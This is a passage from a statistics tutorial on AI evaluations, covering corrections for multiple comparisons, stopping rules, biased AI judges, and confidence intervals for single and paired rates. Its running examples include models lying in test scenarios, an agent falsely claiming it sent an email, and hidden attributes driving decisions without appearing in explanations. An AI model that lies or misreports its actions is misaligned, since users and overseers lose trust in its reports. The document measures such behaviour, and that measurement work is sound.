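Shaffer's procedure has more power than Holm's when researchers compare every pair among several models. If models A and B have different rates, model C cannot have the same rate as both. With three models, once the smallest p-value is significant, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true. Shaffer's procedure therefore tests both at 0.05, while Holm's tests the next one at 0.025. With four models there are six comparisons, and Shaffer's procedure divides 0.05 by 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, while Holm's divides it by 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure for small evaluations with three or more conditions.

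All of these procedures depend on a count of the comparisons, which should include those that a researcher tried but did not report, such as other wordings, other scoring rules and subsets of the items. Yang and Wang adjusted for 40 comparisons, 28 of which they had planned before the main data collection. Gemini's improvement on the beams was significant after adjustment for the planned 28 but not for all 40.

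When researchers publish all their tests, readers can estimate the number of false positives without any adjustment. Siu and colleagues ran 270 tests, and 136 gave significant results. If no effects had existed, at most 13.5 would have done so on average. Most of the 136 effects are therefore real, although any single result near the cut-off could be a false positive.

Choosing items by their results is a less obvious kind of selection. Suppose a model lies in 30% of runs on each of 40 scenarios, whatever its instructions. A developer runs the normal instructions, finds lies in 12 scenarios, and keeps only those 12 to test a safeguard that does nothing. If the developer reuses the first run as condition A, about eight of the 12 scenarios will be free of lies in the next run. No scenario can change in the opposite direction, because all 12 started with a lie. The split would be about 8–0,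 and an 8–0 split gives a p-value of 0.008. Running both conditions again on the selected scenarios fixes this.

### Adding items until the result is significant

Writing more scenarios and testing again after a p-value of 0.07 raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose the change has no effect and a developer checks the exact p-value after every new discordant pair, stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05. By the twentieth discordant pair, the chance of a false positive is 10.7%, compared with 4.1% for a single test at that point. With no limit on the number of items, a significant result is eventually certain.

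Planned staged testing avoids this by using stricter cut-offs at the early checks. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use it to search for attributes that influence a model's decisions on job, loan and university applications without appearing as reasons in its explanations. They test each attribute on a growing number of applications, comparing a version that emphasizes it with a version that removes it. If t is the fraction of the available applications used so far, the cut-off is

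2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is 1.96 for an overall level of 0.05. The cut-off is about 0.0001 after a quarter of the applications, 0.006 after half, 0.024 after three quarters and 0.05 at the end. Using the full 0.05 at the end lets the total error rate rise slightly above 5%. The classic O'Brien–Fleming design, on which the formula is based, prevents this with a final cut-off of about 0.041 for five equal stages.

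Arcuschin and colleagues also stop testing an attribute when its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping for this reason cannot create false positives. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the computation.

They also guard against selection. A language model proposes the attributes after seeing only 30 applications and none of the tested model's decisions, so the results can't influence which attributes enter the test. They apply a Bonferroni correction for every attribute that enters testing, including those they later drop.

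Their data sets have between 1,336 and 2,500 applications. The method is less useful with 40 items, because there may be only eight discordant pairs after the first 20, and even an 8–0 split (p = 0.008) would not meet the halfway cut-off. A simpler plan is to test at the 0.01 level after 20 items and at the 0.04 level after all 40. The two error rates add up to at most 5%, and an 8–0 split after 20 items would be enough to stop early.

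For leaderboards that add results continually, Kotawala uses anytime-valid tests, which remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop. These tests require a threshold about twice as high.

### Graders that favour one condition

The argument so far assumes that the scores are correct. Random grading errors do little harm to the test if they are equally common under both conditions. They make real effects harder to detect, but when there is no effect they are as likely to put an item in b as in c. *MARO* notes that an AI judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) can give different verdicts on the same answer even at its least random setting. This adds the same harmless kind of noise.

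Judging errors that differ between conditions are much more dangerous. Suppose a model never lies under either set of instructions, but the revised instructions make its replies longer and vaguer. A judge wrongly reports a lie in 5% of the replies under A and 25% under B. With 40 scenarios, the expected number of pairs with a lie reported only under A is 1.5, and only under B is 9.5. A 10–1 split, which is close to these counts, has a p-value of 0.012. The test would correctly detect a difference in the scores, but the judge's errors would have caused it.

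Arawjo's simulations show that frequent agreement with people, which researchers often cite to defend an AI judge, does not rule out a high risk of false positives. For yes/no scores, Arawjo measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Higher kappa lowered the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81, a level that researchers often call "almost perfect", still had a false positive rate of about 37%. For numerical scores, the risk was often highest when agreement was high.

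For example, suppose people would mark half of the answers positive under both conditions. A judge agrees with them completely under A, but under B it also marks as positive another 10% of the answers, which people would mark negative. Overall agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.90, yet the judge has created a false difference of 10 percentage points between the conditions. If a quarter of the items are discordant, this difference would be significant four times out of five with about 190 items. Collecting more items would make it significant more often without correcting the judge's error.

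In an example from Arawjo, an ensemble of six language-model judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and its agreement with trained raters was "substantial" (weighted kappa 0.66). The topics differed significantly in the judges' scores (p = 0.0002) but not in the trained raters' scores for all the essays (p = 0.47). The judges had been slightly generous on one topic and slightly harsh on another. Judge bias can also hide an effect. In a second example, which uses synthetic data, scores from a judge that favoured long answers showed no benefit from a change that made answers shorter and better.

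For large data sets, Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. People grade a random subset, and the method uses their grades to estimate the judge's error under each condition, subtract it and widen the interval accordingly. Arawjo's software requires at least 50 items for this, with a recommended 30 human grades per condition. With 40 scenarios, people might as well grade all 80 transcripts, without knowing which condition each one came from. Checking only the discordant pairs would miss, for example, a pair in which the model lied only under A but the judge reported a lie under both conditions, because that pair would look like an agreement.

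A developer can also calculate how many grading errors it would take to make a result non-significant. If some of the 14 scenarios positive only under B were false alarms, they would drop out of the discordant pairs. With six such errors the split would be 8–1, which is still significant (p = 0.039), but with seven it would be 7–1, which is not (p = 0.070).

A fixed scoring rule avoids the problem of a biased judge, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Siu and colleagues score each scenario by whether the agent called a particular tool, such as the one for sending email. They point out that an agent that falsely says it has sent an email passes the version of a scenario in which it should refuse, because it never called the tool.

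### What caused the change

A significant result from a valid test with correct scores shows that the outcome changed between A and B, but not which part of the difference between them caused the change.

When Siu and colleagues added the author label, they also added about 170 tokens of text, including an instruction to refuse requests from unverified sources. The higher pass rate is therefore an effect of the label and the instruction together. In the memo scenarios, their permissions list gave the permissions of the memo's author and was empty when the author was unverified. They meant it to show the model what the author could authorize, but it also revealed whether the author was trustworthy. GPT-5.4's 8–1 gain with this list might have come from either kind of information.

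The usual remedy is a control condition that shares everything except the intended cause. Yang and Wang tested whether telling a model a design's physical limit would help it reject impossible designs. They compared a sheet stating the limit with a note about formatting that had the same number of words. Opus 5 rejected 19 of 40 impossible designs with the note and 39 of 40 with the sheet, so the length of the added text cannot explain the difference. But the sheet also stated whether the design was above or below the limit, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that the model may have followed that statement instead of using the number.

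A second kind of control checks for a general shift in behaviour. Yang and Wang's scoring rule, which deducts nine points for a wrong answer, made several models reject more impossible designs. It also made Haiku 5.5 reject 16 of 20 sound beams. The rise in rejections was real, but for Haiku it partly reflected a greater tendency to decline. Similarly, a safeguard against lying could appear to work because it makes a model say less.

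Testing several versions of the same change can help isolate the cause. Arcuschin and colleagues varied the apparent gender of job applicants in several ways, including pronouns, first names and explicit descriptions such as "male Director". Any of these could have a side effect. For example, a new name may also suggest a different age or background. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, four versions passed the researchers' tests, and all four favoured women, by between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points. Four unrelated side effects would be unlikely to all point the same way. Arcuschin and colleagues also use a language model to filter out variations that change something else, though some odd combinations get through.

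### When the claim is reliable

The 14–1 split would be strong evidence that the revised instructions increased lying in the 40 scenarios if the developer met these conditions:

- The developer ran both conditions in the same period, in fresh sessions and in mixed order, and a rerun of one condition showed no lopsided split.
- The scenarios were distinct, or the analysis kept near-duplicates together.
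- The choice of scenarios did not depend on the results in the comparison.
- The developer fixed the outcome, the version of the test and the stopping rule in advance, and adjusted for every comparison.
- The graders did not know which condition they were grading, or a fixed rule did the scoring and measured the right behaviour.
- A control condition ruled out other differences between the two sets of instructions, such as length.

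Without the last condition, the result would still show that replacing the instructions increased lying, but not which part of the instructions was responsible. A very small p-value can remain significant after correction for a large number of comparisons, but it doesn't rule out a biased grader or a drifting model, since these can also produce very small p-values.

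## The Wilson interval for a single rate

The McNemar test on the 14–1 split shows that the revised instructions changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how common the behaviour is under either version. The observed rates were 3 in 40 and 16 in 40, and another 40 scenarios from the same source would have given somewhat different rates. An interval around each rate shows how far off it might be.

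### The textbook interval

Most introductory textbooks teach the *Wald interval*, which puts an equal margin on both sides of the observed rate p̂ = k/n:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the estimated standard error, and the middle 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean. For 16 positive cases out of 40, the interval runs from 24.8% to 55.2%, which is reasonable. For 3 out of 40, it runs from −0.7% to 15.7%, but a rate cannot be negative. The lower limit is also below zero for 1 or 2 out of 40.

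If the behaviour occurs in 0 of 40 items, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if the developer had proved that the behaviour never occurs. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals and limits below 0% or above 100% on real test sets, including the 20 LangChain questions and a 15-problem AIME paper.

These faults lower the coverage. If a model lies in 2% of scenarios, 45% of sets of 40 scenarios will contain no lie. The Wald interval misses the true rate in all of those sets, so its coverage is only about 55%. The formula estimates the standard error from the same count as the rate, so when a set contains too few positive cases, the estimated rate is too low and the margin is also too narrow.

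### Deriving Wilson's interval

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, avoided this by testing every possible true rate p with the standard error that p itself implies. If the true rate is p, the observed rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A *score test* at the 0.05 level therefore does not reject p as long as

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

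The Wilson interval consists of all the values of p that pass this test. To find its limits, square both sides, multiply by n and collect the terms in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n ≤ 0

This quadratic is negative between its two roots, so the roots are the limits of the interval. The usual formula for solving a quadratic gives

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

For a 95% interval, z² is 3.84. With 16 positive cases out of 40, the first term is 17.92/43.84, or 40.9%. The square root is √(9.6 + 0.96) = 3.25, so the margin is 1.96 × 3.25/43.84, or 14.5 points. The interval runs from 26.3% to 55.4%.

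With 3 out of 40, the first term is 11.2% and the margin is 8.6 points, so the interval runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. It is lopsided around the observed 7.5% because the test's standard error depends on the assumed true rate. The standard error is 2.5 points if the true rate is 2.6%, and 6.3 points if it is 19.9%. The observed rate is 1.96 standard errors from each limit, using the standard error at that limit. The Wald interval uses a standard error of 4.2 points in both directions, which is too large on the lower side and too small on the upper side.

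With no positive cases, the quadratic reduces to (n + z²)p² − z²p ≤ 0, so the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²). For 40 items, the upper limit is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8%. Observing no lies in 40 scenarios is therefore compatible with a true lying rate of about one in eleven. The upper limit is 20.4% for 15 items and 3.7% for 100.

### The pull towards one half

The midpoint of the Wilson interval is usually not the observed rate. It is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half:

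midpoint = n/(n + z²) × p̂ + z²/(n + z²) × ½

The midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is the rate that would result from adding 3.84 imaginary items, half of them positive, to the observed items. This is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half, with weights of 91% and 9% when there are 40 items. For 16 positives out of 40, the midpoint is 40.9%, compared with an observed rate of 40%. For 3 out of 40, it is 11.2%, compared with 7.5%. The weight on one half is 20% with 15 items and falls to 1% with 400.

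The best single estimate for 3 out of 40 is still 7.5%, and a report should give that figure with the interval. The pull toward one half does not mean that the true rate is likely to be closer to one half than the observed rate is. The midpoint is higher than 7.5% because a true rate well above 7.5% can easily produce only three positive cases, while the true rate cannot be more than 7.5 percentage points lower. The adjustment also keeps the limits between 0% and 100% and stops the interval from shrinking to a point.

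### Other intervals for one rate

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is calculated from the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more positive cases would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. Its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate, so it is often called "exact". Like the exact McNemar test, it is conservative.

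The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a standard distribution of plausible rates (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½), updates it with the data, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this interval is almost the same as a Clopper–Pearson interval with the mid-p adjustment.

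The *Agresti–Coull interval* adds the Wilson interval's imaginary items to the data, about two positive and two negative for a 95% interval, and then applies the Wald formula. The percentile *bootstrap* repeatedly resamples the observed 40 items and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

| Interval | 16 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 24.8% to 55.2% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 0% to 0% |
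| Bootstrap | 25.0% to 55.0% | 0% to 17.5% | 0% to 0% |
| Jeffreys | 25.9% to 55.4% | 2.2% to 18.7% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Wilson | 26.3% to 55.4% | 2.6% to 19.9% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Agresti–Coull | 26.3% to 55.4% | 1.9% to 20.6% | −1.7% to 10.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 24.9% to 56.7% | 1.6% to 20.4% | 0% to 8.8% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for 16 out of 40, but it does for low counts. The bootstrap fails for the same reason as the Wald interval, because resampling from a set with no positive cases can never produce one. The Agresti–Coull interval can still go slightly below zero, and software usually cuts it off there.

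The choice of interval also matters more in very small sets. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the example of a classifier that is right for 7 out of 10 participants, with a 95% interval from 34.8% to 93.3%. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The Wilson interval runs from 39.7% to 89.2%, which is 9 points narrower but still very wide.

### Why coverage oscillates

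An interval's coverage depends on the true rate and changes in jumps. A set of 40 items has only 41 possible counts, each with its own interval. The coverage at a given true rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. If a slight change in the true rate moves it outside one of these intervals, the coverage drops by the whole probability of that interval's count.

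Suppose the true rate is 50%. The Wald interval for 14 out of 40 ends at 49.8%, so it excludes the true rate, and by symmetry so does the interval for 26 out of 40. Only counts from 15 to 25 produce a Wald interval that contains 50%, so the coverage is the total probability of those counts, 91.9%. The Wilson interval for 14 out of 40 ends slightly above 50%, so the intervals for counts from 14 to 26 all contain the true rate and the coverage is 96.2%.

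Brown and colleagues show that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic. With 100 items, it is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% but 91.1% if the true rate is 10.7%, because the upper limit of the interval for 6 positives out of 100 falls between those rates. Adding items can lower the coverage. For a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 items, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. For a true rate of 0.5%, it rises slowly to 94.5% with 591 items, then falls to 79.2% with 592 because the interval for a single positive no longer reaches 0.5%.

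The usual textbook precautions do not prevent this. Brown and colleagues reviewed 11 popular textbooks and found a common rule: use the Wald interval only if the expected numbers of positive and negative cases are both at least 5, or both at least 10. With 40 items and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but the coverage is only 91.9%. We also can't check whether the rule is met, because it depends on the unknown true rate.

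Coverage oscillates to some extent with any standard interval for yes/no data, but it oscillates around 95% for the Wilson interval and is mostly below 95% for the Wald interval. Brown and colleagues calculated that, in very large sets with at least one expected positive case, coverage falls as low as 92% for the Wilson interval and 86% for the Wald interval.

For sets of up to 40 items, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) recommend either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, which have similar coverage and width. For larger sets, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simple and all three intervals are then very similar. In sets of up to about 20 items, the Agresti–Coull interval is 2 to 4 points wider on average than the Jeffreys interval. Their 2002 paper, *Confidence intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, confirmed mathematically that it is the longest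 of the three. In a comment on the 2001 paper, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull wrote that they preferred the Wilson interval for practical work and their own for elementary teaching.

### Simulations for AI evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested whether these results hold for evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They calculated several kinds of interval for every data set, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each kind contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times, and the results barely changed.

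When the questions were independent, the Wald and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below the stated level. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage stayed close to the stated level for the Wilson interval and for a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand. Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

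The Bayesian interval did well partly because it assumes that the true rates follow a uniform distribution, and the design drew them from one. When the two match, the interval has exactly 95% coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from narrower ranges instead, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small sets. The Wilson interval has no such advantage, so its result is more informative.

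Arawjo tested single-rate intervals on the synthetic and real data described earlier, with 2,000 runs for each combination of settings.

| 95% interval | Mean coverage, synthetic data | Coverage with 15 items | Worst cell | Mean width | Mean coverage, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% | 18.3 points | 91.0% |
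| Uniform-prior Bayesian | 94.9% | 96.7% | 81.0% | 20.9 points | 95.9% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% | 20.2 points | 95.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% | 20.9 points | 95.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points | 97.5% |

The Wald interval is the narrowest in the table, but only because it understates the uncertainty. Its lowest coverage in the table is about what one would expect with 10 items and a true rate of 2% or 98%. In 82% of such sets, every item has the same outcome, so the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. It did better on the real data, probably because fewer of the pass rates were extreme, but its coverage with 15 items was still only 85%.

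Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no data. The Jeffreys interval did equally well, and Arawjo chose Wilson only because the software package's other default methods for yes/no data are not Bayesian.

### Questions that come in clusters

All of these results depend on the items being independent. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks in which several questions share a passage of text, so a model tends to get many of them right or many wrong. Each passage had its own success rate, which varied around the model's overall rate.

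In small data sets, the Wald interval again had poor coverage, even with clustered standard errors, the usual correction for large samples. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals also had poor coverage because they assume independent questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the passages explicitly had the right coverage at every sample size. Here too, the method assumed the model that had generated the data, so it may do less well on real benchmarks. The simulated clustering was also strong, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between two questions on the same passage.

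A rough correction is to divide both k and n by the design effect before using Wilson's formula. In the earlier example of eight stories with five versions each, the design effect was 3, so 16 out of 40 would count as 5.3 out of 13.3, and the interval would widen from 26%–55% to 19%–66%. With only eight stories, the correlation between versions is very uncertain, so trying several values for it helps.

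### Rare behaviours and guaranteed bounds

The Wilson interval's coverage is worst when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. With 40 items, the interval for one positive case starts at 0.443%. If the true rate is just below that, the interval contains it only when there are no positive cases, which happens about 84% of the time. Coverage also dips to 89% for true rates just under 1.4% and to 92% for those just under 2.6%.

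Brown and colleagues show that, with n items, the deepest dip in coverage occurs at a true rate of about 0.1765/n, where coverage remains 83.8% however large n becomes. Arawjo's simulations did not show this dip because they included no pass rate below 2%.

When the interval misses the true rate in these dips, it is usually too high. If a model lies in one of 40 scenarios, the interval's lower limit is 0.44%, but the true rate may be slightly lower. Brown and colleagues offer a correction that reduces the lower limit for very small counts. For sets of fewer than 50 items, the corrected limit is 0.051/n for one positive case and 0.355/n for two. With 40 items, these are 0.13% and 0.89%, instead of 0.44% and 1.4%.

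A developer who claims that a dangerous behaviour is rare relies on the upper limit, and a bound with guaranteed coverage is the better choice for that claim. The Wilson interval has good coverage when averaged over true rates from 0% to 100%, but the claim concerns a rate near zero, and an upper limit that is too low could lead to the release of an unsafe model. The Wilson upper limit is slightly too low for some small counts. For 3 positive cases out of 40, it is 19.9%, but if that were the true rate, three or fewer positive cases would occur 3.0% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

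The error rate of the Clopper–Pearson upper limit never exceeds the intended rate, and at low counts the limit is close to Wilson's. For 3 out of 40 it is 20.4%, compared with 19.9% for Wilson, and for 0 out of 40 both round to 8.8%. Brown and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wastefully conservative for general use unless strict coverage is required, and they mention that narrower exact intervals exist.

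The Jeffreys interval is a poor choice for this purpose. Its upper limit for 0 out of 40 is 6.0%, but a model with that true rate would show no positive cases in 8% of 40-item sets. Brown and colleagues therefore advise replacing that limit with the Clopper–Pearson upper limit.

If only the upper limit matters, the developer can put the whole 5% error on that side. With no positive cases in n independent items, the upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same formula that Sethi uses for discordant pairs. For 40 items, this gives 7.2%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, or 7.5%.

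The same formula gives the number of items needed to show that a behaviour is rare, if none of them is positive. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 items. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. A few dozen scenarios therefore can't support a claim that a behaviour occurs less than 1% of the time.

These guarantees also depend on the grader. If it catches only half of the lies, the 7.2% bound applies to the lies it catches, and the bound on all lies is 14.4%.

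### Misreadings of a 95% interval

The most common mistake is to say that there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 26% and 55%. The 95% refers to how often the method's intervals contain the true rate over many data sets. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people often read a confidence interval as if it were a Bayesian credible interval, which does give such a probability if its prior is appropriate. For 16 out of 40, the Jeffreys interval is almost the same as the Wilson interval, so the mistake matters little to someone with no other information about the rate. It matters more to someone who has such information. If ten earlier evaluations of similar models all found rates below 10%, the true rate is probably closer to the lower end of the interval, or below it.

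If an unchanged model were run on a second set of 40 scenarios, its observed rate would fall inside the first set's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, rather than the 95% people expect, because the second set has its own sampling error in addition to that of the first.

Some rates inside the interval are more plausible than others. A result of 16 out of 40 is almost six times as likely if the true rate is 40% as if it is 26.3%, the lower limit. The fit changes only slightly at the limit itself, so a true rate of 26%, just outside the interval, fits the data almost as well as one of 27%, just inside it.

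The interval accounts only for the error from having a limited number of items, not for a biased grader or for scenarios that differ from the situations in which people will use the model. If the developer wrote the 40 scenarios to provoke lying, the rate in ordinary use could be far below 26%, and adding thousands more scenarios of the same kind would only make the estimate of the provoked rate more precise.

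The Wilson interval tends to be too wide for a claim about the average rate on exactly those 40 scenarios, because the formula assumes that every scenario has the same chance of a lie. If the model almost always lies in some scenarios and almost never in others, the count would vary less between repeats of the same set than the formula assumes. Running each scenario several times would show how much it varies.

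## Intervals for the difference between paired rates

A Wilson interval describes one condition. Charts often show two intervals as error bars, and readers check whether they overlap. Arawjo lists this check among the common ways of deciding which model is best, and points out that it does not answer that question.

### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Wilson intervals for two paired rates can overlap even when the exact McNemar test gives a small p-value, so overlap doesn't show that the conditions could easily be equal. Suppose a behaviour appears in 12 of 40 scenarios under condition A and in 20 of the same 40 under condition B. The intervals, 18% to 45% and 35% to 65%, overlap by ten points. If all 12 scenarios that were positive under A were also positive under B, the other eight positives under B are the only discordant pairs, and the exact p-value is 0.008.

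The overlap check is too strict even for two separate groups. If both intervals have a margin of m, they separate only when the rates differ by more than 2m. The errors in the two rates are unlikely to reach their extremes in opposite directions at once, so the 95% margin for the difference is only √2 × m, or about 1.4m. In large samples, requiring the intervals to separate amounts to testing at a significance level of about 0.006.

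With paired data, the check has a second fault, because the two intervals don't show how much of the item-to-item variation pairing removes.

In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) trained seven models on Arabic and tested them before and after on the same 100 reading questions in other languages. In Amharic, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 75 correct answers to 81. The Wilson intervals, 66% to 82% and 72% to 87%, overlap heavily. Yet the exact McNemar p-value is 0.031, because the model corrected six of its earlier wrong answers and got no new ones wrong.

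Intervals that don't overlap are a safer guide. The standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors, so a gap between the intervals nearly always means the difference is significant. In the example with 3 and 16 positive cases out of 40, the intervals are 2.6% to 19.9% and 26.3% to 55.4%, and the difference is indeed significant. The two intervals still don't give an interval for the difference. Subtracting opposite limits gives a range of 6 to 53 percentage points, which is much too wide.

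### The paired difference and its standard error

The paired difference is (c − b)/n. Since each item scores +1, −1 or 0, the standard error of the difference follows from the discordant counts and the number of items:

SE = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

The standard error of the difference can vary widely even when the two rates stay the same. Every row below has 12 positive cases out of 40 under A and 20 out of 40 under B.

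| Positive under both | Discordant pairs | Difference | Standard error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8–0 | 20 points | 6.3 points | 0.008 |
| 10 | 10–2 | 20 points | 8.1 points | 0.039 |
| 6 | 14–6 | 20 points | 10.7 points | 0.115 |
| 0 | 20–12 | 20 points | 13.8 points | 0.215 |

In the third row the two outcomes are unrelated, and the standard error equals the one for two separate groups of 40. Haj Ahmed and colleagues found paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones, depending on the model.

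The simplest interval is the paired Wald interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the 14–1 split in 40 scenarios, it is 32.5 ± 16.1 points, or 16.4 to 48.6. Haj Ahmed and colleagues used this formula on their 100 questions. In small sets, the paired interval has the same faults as the Wald interval for one rate, and it has zero width when there are no discordant pairs.

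### Newcombe, Tango and Bonett–Price

Robert Newcombe published a method in 1998 that builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals. The true difference could be smaller than the observed one because the rate under B is lower than observed, because the rate under A is higher, or both. Let x be the distance from B's observed rate down to its lower Wilson limit, and y the distance from A's observed rate up to its upper limit. The lower limit for the difference is then

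(c − b)/n − √(x² − 2φxy + y²)

where φ is the correlation between the two outcomes, calculated from all four cells of the table. If φ is zero, the two distances combine like the short sides of a right triangle. If it is positive, they partly cancel. Subtracting opposite limits would be correct only if φ were −1. The upper limit uses the other two distances in the same way.

For the 40 scenarios, x is 13.7 points and y is 12.4. The correlation φ is 0.155, but Newcombe's preferred version shrinks positive correlations to allow for the small sample, which reduces it to 0.058. The lower limit is 32.5 − 17.9 = 14.6 points, and the upper limit is 48.4. Calculating φ requires the full table, so b, c and n alone are not enough to calculate this interval.

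Toshiro Tango, also in 1998, extended Wilson's idea to paired data. Tango's interval contains every possible difference Δ that a score test would not reject:

|c − b − nΔ| ≤ 1.96 × √(n(2q + Δ(1 − Δ)))

Here q is the unknown chance that an item is positive only under A. For each Δ, the method uses the q that best fits the data if the true difference is Δ. When Δ is zero, 2nq equals b + c, and the test becomes McNemar's formula without the continuity correction. The interval therefore excludes zero exactly when that formula gives a p-value below 0.05. A short computer search finds the limits. For the 40 scenarios, Tango's interval runs from 15.9 to 48.8 points.

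Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed a simpler method in 2012. It adds two imaginary items to the data, one positive only under A and one positive only under B, and then applies the Wald formula. With 14 and 1 discordant pairs in 40 scenarios, the steps are:

1. The adjusted counts are 15 and 2, out of 42.
2. The adjusted difference is 13/42, or 31.0 points.
3. The variance of the scores is 17/42 − (13/42)² = 0.309.
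4. The standard error is √(0.309/42), or 8.6 points.
5. The interval is 31.0 ± 16.8, or 14.1 to 47.8 points.

The imaginary items pull the midpoint slightly towards zero and stop the interval from shrinking to a point. As with the Wilson interval, the best single estimate is still the observed difference of 32.5 points.

| Interval | 14–1 in 40 items | 8–0 in 40 items | 5–0 in 20 items | 0–0 in 40 items |
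|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 16.4 to 48.6 | 7.6 to 32.4 | 6.0 to 44.0 | 0 to 0 |
| Newcombe | 14.6 to 48.4 | 6.5 to 32.2 | 3.8 to 46.9 | −5.8 to 5.8 |
| Tango | 15.9 to 48.8 | 9.5 to 34.8 | 4.9 to 46.9 | −8.8 to 8.8 |
| Bonett–Price | 14.1 to 47.8 | 5.5 to 32.6 | 1.2 to 44.3 | −6.6 to 6.6 |

The 8–0 column uses the rates of 12 and 20 out of 40 from the overlap example. In the 5–0 column, no items are positive under A, and in the last column, 12 items are positive under both conditions. For the 14–1 split, the methods differ by about two points at the lower end of the interval and one at the upper end, which is small compared with the interval's width of more than 30 points. They differ more when the discordant pairs are few or all go one way.

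### The discordant odds ratio

The discordant odds ratio c/b is the other common summary, and it has an exact interval. The share of discordant pairs that favour B is an ordinary rate, 14 out of 15 in the example, and its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 68.1% to 99.83%. Dividing each limit by one minus itself converts it to odds, which gives an interval from about 2.1 to about 590 for the estimated odds ratio of 14. StatsDirect gives R code for this calculation.

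The upper limit is very large because it depends on a single pair. When only one of 15 discordant pairs favours A, the true share favouring A could be a fraction of a percent, and the odds in B's favour rise steeply as that share approaches zero. Different methods therefore give very different upper limits. Converting the Wilson interval for 14 out of 15 gives odds from 2.4 to 83. Both calculations support the claim that B wins at least twice as many discordant pairs as it loses, but neither gives a useful upper limit on the ratio.

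Even a precise odds ratio would describe only the items on which the conditions differ. The estimate would still be 14 if the 15 discordant pairs came from 4,000 scenarios instead of 40. In the 40 scenarios, the rates are 7.5% under A and 40% under B, so the behaviour is 5.3 times as common under B, and the ordinary odds ratio calculated from those rates is 8.2. A reader who sees "14 times" without an explanation will probably take it for the ratio of the rates.

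StatsDirect makes this mistake in its own example, a comparison of two culture media. The discordant pairs split 12–2, so their ratio is 6, with an exact interval from 1.34 to 55.2. StatsDirect calls this ratio a relative risk and interprets the interval as if it compared how often bacteria grew on each medium overall. But bacteria grew 32 out of 50 times on A and 22 out of 50 times on B, so growth was only 1.45 times as common on A. The ratio of overall growth rates could be 55 only if the rate on B were below 2%.

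When b is zero, the ratio is infinite. A common fix is to add one half to each count, which gives (c + ½)/(b + ½). Siu and colleagues did this throughout their tables. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the author label, it gained 19 memo scenarios and lost none, so the adjusted ratio is 39. That value depends mostly on the amount added. Adding one to each count would give 20, and adding one tenth would give 191. If one of the 19 scenarios had been lost instead of gained, the ratio with one half added would have been 12.3.

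When b is zero, the adjusted ratio is always 2c + 1, so it only restates the number of discordant pairs. It can also be higher when the evidence is weaker. In the same tables, a 2–0 split has an adjusted ratio of 5.0 and a p-value of 0.5, while a 15–3 split has a ratio of 4.4 and a p-value of 0.008. The exact interval for the 19–0 split, which runs from 4.7 to infinity, is a more accurate description because the data put a lower bound on the ratio but no upper bound.

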